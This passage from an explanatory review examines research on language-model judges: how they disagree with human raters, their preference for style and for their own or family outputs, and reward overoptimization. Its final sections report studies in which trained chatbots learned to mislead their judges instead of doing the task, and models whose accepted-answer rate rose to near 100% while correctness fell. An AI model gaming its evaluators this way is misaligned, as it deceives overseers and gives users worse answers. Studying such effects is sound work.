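Users and judges rewarded different things when they compared whole reports. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a website where people upload a dataset with a question about it. Two language-model agents that can run code each analyse the data and write a report. The user reads both without knowing which model wrote which, and votes for the better one. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. The reports averaged 13 pages, and the analyses produced about ten figures each.

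Sun and colleagues then had three judges compare 500 of the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users' votes 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. The researchers also measured how often the users and the judges chose the report that had more of a given feature:

| Report chosen | Users | Average of three judges | Users minus judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 points |
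| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

A tool call is an action the agent takes, such as running a script or opening a file. The judges' written explanations also emphasised validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

Users probably preferred reports with more pages because they liked charts, which take up space. They were only 2.9 points more likely than the judges to choose the report with more words. Sun and colleagues suggest that people reading about their own data want to find the main results quickly, and that charts make this easier than dense text does.

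The 13-point difference for figures has a 95% interval of 6.5 to 19.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it may not apply to the whole website. The report with more figures won 69.7% of the time in the sample of 500 but only 57.2% across all 2,038 votes, and the report with more pages won 68.9% in the sample but 50.4% overall. A random sample of that size would hardly ever differ so much from the whole, and the paper does not explain the difference. It also does not say whether the judges saw the charts as images. A judge that received only the text would have little reason to reward charts.

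The disagreements changed the ranking of the 12 models. The rank correlation with the users' ranking was 0.455 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.538 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.643 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. All three are low, and the first two are not clearly above what unrelated rankings of 12 models could produce by chance. But the users' ranking was also imprecise, because 500 comparisons give each model only about 83 appearances. On the full set of votes, the models in fifth to tenth place were within about 80 rating points of one another, so their order in a smaller sample would be largely due to chance. A second sample of human votes might not have matched the first closely either, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

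### Better charts or a more correct analysis?

Sun and colleagues looked separately at 37 comparisons in which one report had better figures and the other was more correct. GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro each chose the more correct report in 29 (78.4%), and Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose it in 25 (67.6%). The users chose it in only 15 (40.5%). On the face of it, attractive charts distracted people, but not the judges, from errors.

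However, the judges had decided which report was more correct. The 37 comparisons are those where the judges agreed that one report was more correct and the other had better figures. A judge that prefers a report is likely to rate it as more correct too, so its choice and its assessment of correctness will tend to match even when the assessment is wrong. But a user who disagreed with the judges about which report was more correct, and voted accordingly, would count as having chosen the less correct one.

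To show that the users were wrong, someone other than the judges would have to establish which reports were correct. For example, statisticians could check the analyses without seeing anyone's votes. The judges may well have been right in many cases. In one comparison of survival analyses, two judges preferred a report that properly accounted for censoring, which occurs when researchers stop observing a person before the event of interest happens. They also credited it for not treating a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Both are sound statistical practices, but the user chose the other report, which had stronger charts.

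The judges chose the report they had agreed was less correct in roughly a quarter of the cases, so charts or something else sometimes outweighed correctness for them too. The users' 40.5% has a 95% interval of about 26% to 57%, so the users may have had no consistent preference for either report. Most of the disagreement between judges and users must have come from outside these 37 comparisons, because each judge disagreed with the users on about 165 of the 500.

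### Two valid charts of the same data

Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, compared only charts without obvious faults, to keep correctness from affecting the choice. They made 24 pairs, each showing two ways to answer the same question about a dataset. Ten volunteers who regularly used charts picked the better chart in each pair or called the two equal. Five models that can read images judged each pair ten times, with enough randomness for their answers to vary.

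The volunteers often disagreed with each other, while the models mostly gave the same verdict every time. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Chat and GPT-4V were each more consistent than the volunteers on at least 21 of the 24 pairs. A model as divided as the volunteers would have been more consistent on about 11. The fifth model, Phi-4, came closer to the human pattern, but apparently by accident, because it misidentified or failed to name the chart type in 57% of its responses.

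Bakshi and colleagues call the four models overconfident. Comparing them with the volunteers is not quite fair, because asking one model ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people once, and a single volunteer might have been just as consistent. Still, if an experiment uses one judge for every comparison, that judge's preferences decide all the pairs on which people are divided, which can make model-judged and human-judged win rates differ, as described earlier. When most people agreed, the models could agree with them. In a pair of charts about stock prices, only one volunteer chose a cluttered scatter plot over a bar chart, and the four models chose the bar chart in all 40 runs.

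### Style and measured ability

A preference for style is more worrying if a judge rewards it in place of safety or accuracy. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues tested this in *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They compared win rates from Arena-Hard, with a version of GPT-4 as judge, with results on SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests that have known correct answers. The tests contain 152,380 items and cover knowledge, instruction following and safety.

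The table shows three models built from Llama 3 8B with different training data, before and after DPO:

| Training | Judge's win rate | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tulu and DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 |
| UltraChat and DPO | 13.8 | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 |
| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
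| Magpie and DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |

The Magpie model with DPO had more than nine times the win rate of the Tulu model without it, but scored lower on all three groups of tests. DPO raised the judge's win rate every time and lowered knowledge scores by one to two points. It improved safety scores by five points for Magpie and by less than one point for the other models. The changes in instruction following were too small to distinguish from chance.

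To find out what each judge was rewarding, Feuer and colleagues had it give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and an overall verdict. Across the models, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

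The near-perfect correlation for style does not prove that style determined the overall verdict. The judge gave all its verdicts on a pair together, so its overall preference may have shaped its verdict on style instead. "Style" is also the vaguest of the five criteria, so it can most easily reflect a general impression.

Feuer and colleagues got more direct evidence by editing answers. They changed the answers of the DPO-trained Magpie model in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone cut the model's score by 96%, and compressing the answers cut it by 63%. Changing an important fact in every answer, for example by replacing "always" with "never", cut it by only 13%.

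The judge was clearly lenient about factual errors, but the factual edit changed only one claim in an answer, while the sarcastic edit affected every sentence. Feuer and colleagues also did not have people judge the edited answers. Human raters might likewise have rejected a deliberately irritating chatbot and missed a wrong fact in an otherwise good answer, particularly if it sounded confident.

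This leniency doesn't necessarily contradict the DSArena result, where judges chose the report they considered more correct more often than users did, because the two experiments measured different things. GPT-4o-mini had to notice an error by itself, while the DSArena figures include only cases where the judges thought they had found a difference in correctness. The DSArena judges were also much newer models. A judge that favors correct answers can still miss errors, and it will then choose based on other features of the answers.

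Human votes don't match tests with known answers very closely either. Feuer and colleagues compared how four benchmarks ranked eight leading models. The ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. The ranking from Arena-Hard, which uses a model as the judge, had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. The human votes were somewhat closer to the tests, but with only eight models the difference could be due to chance. Replacing the judge with people might therefore have reduced the mismatch between preference and measured ability, but probably would not have removed it.

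## Do judges favour their own answers?

In the Guanaco tournament, GPT-4's verdicts imply that its own answers would beat an average opponent's 91% of the time, while the human raters' votes imply 76%. The difference may be self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality justifies. But a judge that rates its own answers highly may also be right, or may be guessing on questions it can't answer.

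### Better, biased or guessing?

In *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, the starting point for much of the research on this question, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models preferred their own news summaries to those by other models or by people. Models that were better at recognising their own summaries preferred them more strongly, and the researchers concluded that recognition probably causes the preference. If so, hiding the models' names is not enough to make a judge impartial.

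A model's preference for its own answers is a bias only if the answers' quality doesn't justify it. If experts would choose a model's answers in 80% of comparisons and the model does too, the win rate it gives itself is correct. *Play Favorites* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives to its own and other models' answers, after accounting for independent human experts' ratings of their quality. In a test with nine judges and more than 5,000 answers, some judges, including GPT-4o, still favoured their own answers.

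Guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation for apparent self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem often can't tell which of two solutions is correct. If it picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time. A researcher who counts these choices will find a strong self-preference, even though who wrote the answers had no effect on the model's choices.

A judge may also favour its own answers because it repeats its mistakes. One reader of *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that marking an answer to a multiple-choice question means answering the question again and comparing the results. A model marking its own wrong answer will often make the same mistake again and mark the answer correct.

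### Credit that a judge hasn't earned

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out to separate self-preference from guessing. They had judges compare their own answers with an opponent's in cases where something other than the judge determined which was better, such as the known solution to a mathematics problem. They use three quantities:

- Acc, or task accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is the better one.
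- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is better.

The judge's total vote for itself is (1 − Acc) × ILSP + Acc × LSP. Subtracting Acc, the share of votes it deserves, gives

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The part before the minus sign is credit the judge hasn't earned, and the part after it is merit the judge fails to recognise. For a judge with an Acc of 0.4, an ILSP of 0.5 and an LSP of 0.9,

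bias = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26

This judge picks its own answers 66% of the time, but they should win 40% of the time, so it overstates its own win rate by 26 percentage points.

The formula measures the size of the error but doesn't explain it. A judge that chose at random in every comparison would have an ILSP of 0.5, so its bias would be +0.10 if its Acc were 0.4 and −0.20 if its Acc were 0.7. Random voting would therefore make weak models appear to favour their own answers and strong models appear to undervalue theirs.

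### Swapping in another model's poor answer

To measure how much of the ILSP is due to authorship, Roytburg and colleagues added a control. For the questions on which the judge's answer was worse than the opponent's, they found other models whose answers were also worse than that opponent's. The judge then compared each of these replacement answers with the opponent's. If it picks its own worse answers 50% of the time and the replacements 45% of the time, its self-preference is five percentage points, and the other 45 are unrelated to who wrote the answer.

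Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including the one on news summaries, covering 37,448 comparisons. The mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions had known answers. For AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, a majority vote of three other language models decided which answer was better. GPT-5 decided for news summaries. The table averages the published results for each test.

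| Test | Judges | Votes for own worse answer (ILSP) | Excess over replacements | Judges with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 11 | 39.4% | 2.0 points | 2 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 11 | 32.7% | 4.4 | 7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11 | 49.1% | 6.9 | 7 |
| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval | 8 | 38.4% | 6.6 | 5 |
| Translation | 3 | 32.2% | 4.8 | 3 |
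| Truthfulness | 3 | 35.0% | 11.0 | 3 |
| News summaries (two datasets) | 2 | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 |

The paper's abstract and main text describe its best-known figure, 89.6%, differently. The abstract links it to the results that remain significant, while the main text describes it as the share of measured self-preference that the judges' uncertainty accounts for. The detailed results support the main text. Across the 50 pairings of a judge with a test that exclude the news summaries, the control reduced the ILSP by an average of 89.6%, and the average ILSP fell from 38.8 to 4.8 points. With the news summaries included, 28 of 54 results were still significant.

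The ILSP is a poor measure of self-preference because it counts every vote for a worse answer, including ordinary mistakes. Most of it was therefore bound to disappear, so the 89.6% reduction does not show that self-preference nearly vanished. The remaining 4.8 points are a better guide to the size of the bias. They apply only to comparisons that the judge should lose. If it should lose half of all comparisons, they raise its overall win rate by 2.4 points.

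Judges also varied widely around the average. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points in mathematics and 19 in general knowledge, though the mathematics figure is based on only 20 questions it had got wrong. Llama 3.3-70B had an excess of 23 points in general knowledge. The 3-billion-parameter models were close to zero or below it on every test. But larger models get fewer questions wrong, so their stronger preference affects fewer comparisons. If a judge should lose a fifth of its comparisons, a 20-point excess in those adds only four points to its overall win rate.

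On news summaries, where Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own worse summaries about 21 points less often than they chose the replacements. This is weak evidence of a bias against their own work, because a replacement only has to lose to the same opponent and may lose by less than the original did. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, so they may have been better.

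Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Judges and the models that replaced them had similar win rates, with a correlation of 0.85, and excluding replacements from the judge's own family made little difference. They also repeated the analysis on three tests using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, which should remove most of the effect of a judge repeating its own mistakes. Llama 3.3-70B and the two largest Qwen models still favoured themselves by 8 to 13 points, but the average over all eleven judges was about zero. The average was also about zero when replacements didn't have to give the same wrong answer, although the main results imply about four points on the same three tests. Roytburg and colleagues don't explain this difference, so the typical excess could be anywhere from zero to about five points.

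Having the judges reason before they voted did not reliably help. It lowered Llama 3.3-70B's excess in general knowledge from 23 points to 10, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's in mathematics from 9 to 19.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Comparing only equally good answers is another way to rule out that a judge prefers its own answers because they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts from 20 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

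Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had the model compare pairs of other models' answers and counted how often it chose a designated one both times. They subtracted the baseline to get the model's self-preference.

| Judge | Chose own answer in both orders | Baseline | Self-preference | Implied win rate for itself |
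|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 40% | 37% | +2 | 52% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 12% | 27% | −15 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 | 27% |

In the last column, conflicting verdicts count as half a win and are assumed to be equally common whether or not the judge's own answer is involved. An impartial judge would score 50%.

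Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three were close to neutral. The average bias was less than two points in the judge's favour, but the typical bias in either direction was about ten points. Seven of the models were also poor judges in general, picking the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the scores differed by 2.5 points or more. Four of those seven did little better than chance.

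The baseline corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but it can't remove a judge's general tastes, such as a preference for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Each answer in a pair serves as the designated one in turn, so a judge that always chooses the answer with more bullet points will have a baseline of 50%. If that judge also writes more bullet points than its rivals, it will appear to favour itself.

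The results also depend on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equal. Claude's −23 points may mean that Claude undervalues its own answers, or that the two scorers overvalue them. In a human check, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method's on 79.8% of pairs. These were deliberately difficult cases, but a scoring error that consistently favoured one model could still produce a bias of several points. The paper's breakdown by task type helps little because it is inconsistent with the overall figures. One Qwen model's self-preference is 12 points overall but at least 34 points on each of three task types that make up 86% of the prompts.

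Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority of the five choices as its verdict. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured themselves. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the average drop in the other three was much smaller.

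### Answers from the judge's own family

Most experimenters avoid using a model to judge its own answers, but they often use one from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family, using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No judge compared its own answers.

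| Family | Win rate with its own judge | Rivals' average with that judge | Win rate with the other three judges | Own judge minus other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | 42.1% | +7.6 |

Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' win rates for the same family, as in the last column, and found that all four judges favoured their own family, by an average of 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The Yi judge's preference was as large as the Qwen judge's. Comparing a judge's win rate for its own family with its average for the others mostly measures answer quality. Across the four families, that difference had a correlation of 0.95 with estimated ability. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge look fair,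 because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Compared with an impartial judge, judges probably favour their own families by a little less than the difference in the last column, because one of the three other judges in every comparison belongs to the opponent's family and presumably favours it. If all the judges favour their own families by the same amount *d*, that difference is *d* + *d*/3, and an average of 6.7 points makes *d* equal to 5.0.

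On the other hand, inconsistent verdicts probably made the effect look smaller than it was. The judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties.

To check whether answers from models in the judge's own family were actually better, the researchers had people label 400 pairs without knowing where the answers came from. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. Accounting for the human labels did not reduce the family preference. The annotators' kappa was only 0.48, so they could have missed small differences in quality, but such differences are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

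Familiar wording may explain more of this preference. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or fragment of text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable per token to that judge as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to their regression, the family effect fell by 61%. This is a correlation, and predictable text may have other qualities that judges favour. But a judge may favour its own family's text without recognising the source, because the text resembles what it would have written.

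Family preference may also be weaker in some kinds of writing. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed all familiar wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose from 200 ready-made sentences describing possible events, characters, settings and styles for a story. Each model selected the 20 most useful sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each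 one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, 1.09 points, but almost every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. With all ten judges included, the average self-preference was 0.18 points with or without these controls. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. They also found no significant self-preference when they kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them.

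A simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models could in principle have recognised their own selections. But the judges showed no clear preference for their own selections, which fits the idea that familiar wording matters more than authorship. This support is only indirect, because choosing from a list is very different from writing an answer.

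In a further experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had previously scored about equally, one its own and one by another model. They labelled each for the judge, sometimes falsely, as its own or as another language model's.

| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

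All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. The label changed the average score by about 0.42 points, while the true author made almost no difference. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, judges tended to raise scores for selections labelled as their own and lower the rest.

In the short-story experiment, an average lead of 0.21 points on a five-point scale was enough for a 95% win rate, so a label naming the model could change many verdicts. Experimenters normally hide the models' names, but an answer can still reveal which model wrote it, for example when a chatbot mentions its developer. Removing such remarks before judging is an easy precaution.

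### How many points can self-preference explain?

Self-preference can affect a win rate only if the judge is more closely related to one of the two models than to the other. If both are related to the judge, as when a model is compared with its retrained version, the preference should largely cancel out.

If only one of the models being compared is the judge or a relative of it, the controlled studies suggest that its win rate will typically be up to about five points too high. Roytburg and colleagues' results imply about two or three points if the judge should lose half the comparisons, and Awuni and colleagues' imply about five. Individual judges can differ much more. In Yang and colleagues' study, the most extreme were 31 points above and 23 points below an even split, although some of that probably came from general taste or from errors in matching the answers. Experimenters therefore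 can't correct a win rate by subtracting a standard five points, or assume that a judge favours itself.

Arena (2026) compared judges with human voters and reported a much larger figure, with judges choosing their own answers "70% more often than humans do". If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 68%, a gap of 28 points. But this gap includes every difference in taste between the judge and human voters, such as the judge's stronger preference for length or formatting. If judges from other families also liked the model's answers more than people did, that part of the gap would not be self-preference. The Arena figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on self-preference.

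On these estimates, self-preference explains little of the three reversals described earlier. The judges in the DPO study and the short-story experiment were unrelated to the models they compared. Only the tournament result for Guanaco-7B against ChatGPT involved a model related to the judge, since OpenAI made both ChatGPT and GPT-4. A family preference of about five points would account for a fifth of that 25-point gap, and about a third of the 15-point difference between the win rates that GPT-4 and the human raters gave GPT-4.

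On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares every model's answers with its own. If it favours its own, the other models' win rates will all be too low, by similar amounts for models of similar strength. The ranking of those models should hardly change, but a model that people prefer to GPT-4 Turbo by 52% to 48% could easily appear to lose to it.

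## What happens when a model is trained to please a judge?

Developers use judges to train models as well as to test them. They sample answers, score them with a judge or a reward model, and train the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. This changes the mix of answers the judge has to assess, and makes answers that score highly by mistake more common. A judge whose scores matched people's ratings well before training can therefore match them badly afterwards.

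### Selecting for mistakes

Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is its true quality plus an error, and that the error has nothing to do with the quality. The answer with the highest score out of many will usually be a good one, but it will also tend to be one that the judge overrated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of the gain is real when quality and error both follow normal curves:

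real gain = judge-measured gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If quality and error have equal variance, only half of the gain is real.

A judge whose error variance equals the variance in answer quality would look respectable in an ordinary test, since it would pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time. If a model writes 16 answers to each prompt and submits the one the judge scores highest, the submitted answers beat single answers from the same model 94% of the time according to the judge, but 83% of the time according to an evaluator who sees their true quality. If the judge's error variance is only a quarter of the quality variance, it picks the better of two random answers 85% of the time, and 80% of the gain it measures is a real gain in quality.

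Independent errors of this kind exaggerate the winner's margin, but they can't change the winner, because the real gain is still positive. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the errors are of another kind, such as errors that are larger for unusual answers than for typical ones.

Gao and colleagues did observe such a fall. They used a large reward model in place of people and had it label comparisons, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they selected answers with a small reward model, the large one's scores rose at first and later fell. For picking the best of *n* answers, the real gain followed

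real gain = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write, and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. If quality peaked when picking the best of 16 answers, it would return to its starting level at about the best of 4,200.

More training data for the small reward model raised the real gain and reduced the later fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. Two things limit the real gain: how far training moves the model and the number of comparisons, *M*. The second limit rises only with the square root of log *M*, so going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about a fifth, even if every comparison is relevant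 to every prompt. This formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but they again used a reward model, with 70 billion parameters, in place of human judges.

### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared training on simulated preferences with training on human ones. The goal was to let researchers develop training methods cheaply with simulated annotators, then retrain models with the best methods on human votes.

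They built 13 simulated annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The annotators had different prompts and examples, and two of them had instructions to prefer long or short answers. For training, the researchers also reversed a random 25% of the verdicts to imitate human inconsistency. Without these reversals, the pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowd workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowd worker. (The researchers had dropped one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which may have raised the first figure slightly.)

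Every method started from the same small model, LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 written examples. The table shows win rates against Davinci003:

| Method | Trained and judged in simulation | Trained and judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Picking the best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
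| Fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The methods rank in the same order both times. With the other models in the study included, the rank correlation was 0.98. The larger of the two mismatches was between PPO and ChatGPT. The simulated annotators gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61.4%, far ahead of PPO, while the crowd workers gave it 52.9% and ranked it just below PPO. The simulated annotators also gave GPT-4 a win rate nine points higher than the workers did. Self-preference may have contributed to these higher scores, since nine of the 13 annotators ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

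The high correlation shows that simulation can identify good training methods, but not that a model trained in simulation is good, because the two columns describe different models for every method except the starting model. Dubois, Li and colleagues also had crowd workers judge a PPO model trained on the noisy simulated preferences. This training raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% when simulated annotators judged the outputs, but the win rate went from 44% to 43% when crowd workers did.

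A PPO model trained on verdicts from GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt did better, with a human win rate of 50%. Training on human votes gave 55%, roughly twice the improvement that GPT-4's verdicts produced. The researchers note that the noisy annotators imitated people more faithfully but trained a worse model.

### The decline that a single judge missed

Dubois, Li and colleagues also trained a reward model on crowd workers' votes and optimised models against its scores more and more heavily. Win rates judged by the workers rose at first and then fell. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this pattern. But when GPT-4 with the single prompt both supplied the training verdicts and judged the results, the win rate kept rising. In that setup, picking the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result.

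The paper doesn't make clear how much the human win rate declined. It reports a rate of about 51% for picking the best answer from both 16 and 1,024 samples, which looks more like a plateau than a decline.

The researchers attribute the difference mainly to consistency. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from the majority of three others 10% of the time, compared with 35% for the crowd workers. A reward model can copy consistent preferences accurately, which leaves fewer errors for training to exploit. Further tests supported this explanation. Reversing some of GPT-4's verdicts at random produced a decline, while using the pool of 13 annotators without reversals did not. However, the researchers chose a reversal rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced a decline, so the match with human behaviour is partly by design.

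Consistency explains why GPT-4's win rates did not fall, but it doesn't show whether people would have kept liking the answers. The reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 then judged the results, so answers that catered to a preference people don't share would still have counted as improvements. The 50% human win rate came from a model trained for only 30 steps, while full PPO runs lasted 390. Crowd workers did not judge the much more heavily optimised models that GPT-4 rated highest.

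### Judges that reason before they score

Model judges have become much better since 2023, and many now reason at length before giving a verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reasoning makes them safer to train on. The study used another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as its reference standard instead of people.

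The researchers had gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9 and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small chatbots for up to 1,200 steps to earn high scores from these judges. Both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

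The training judges' scores rose close to the maximum almost every time. The reference model's scores depended on the type of judge:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before use | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the trained chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each prompt | 0.90 | Fell after an early rise |
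| 8B, reasoning, without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning text | 0.86 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | Rose to a high level |

Agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, predicted the results of training poorly. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than either of the successful judges did, but chatbots trained with it ended up with low scores. Ordinary agreement tests use answers that nobody has optimised for the judge, so they contain few of the answers that training later produces.

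The high scores in the last two rows were not a success either. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected roughly 100 answers from the best-scoring chatbot, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing the task, which it did in every one. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to rule this out did not help. The reference model's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the effect.

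The same answers did well on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-v2, a public benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. This small chatbot scored 89.6%, between DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On hard prompts it scored only 39.1%. A second version, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Even a small model can evidently game automatic benchmarks without training against the benchmark's own judge.

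No human raters assessed these answers, so the gap between human-judged and model-judged win rates is unknown. It is probably very large, since a user who wanted a story would be unlikely to choose an answer that doesn't attempt one. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer judges may be harder to mislead. The chatbots based on Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result also depends on which model is trained.

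### Training with known answers

Researchers can use mathematics questions to measure the real gain without raters. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) does this with a "hidden anchor", a set of correct answers that the judge never sees and that are not used in training. The gap between the judge and the truth is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right, and the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 77% of all answers, 17 points more than the share that are correct. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that the judge accepts 90% of them, the overall acceptance rate rises to 93% although the model is no better at mathematics.

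Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this in a larger set of experiments. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with eight different judges, none of which saw the correct answer or reasoned before its verdict. The table shows some of the 12 pairings, before training and after 150 steps:

| Model trained | Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
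|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
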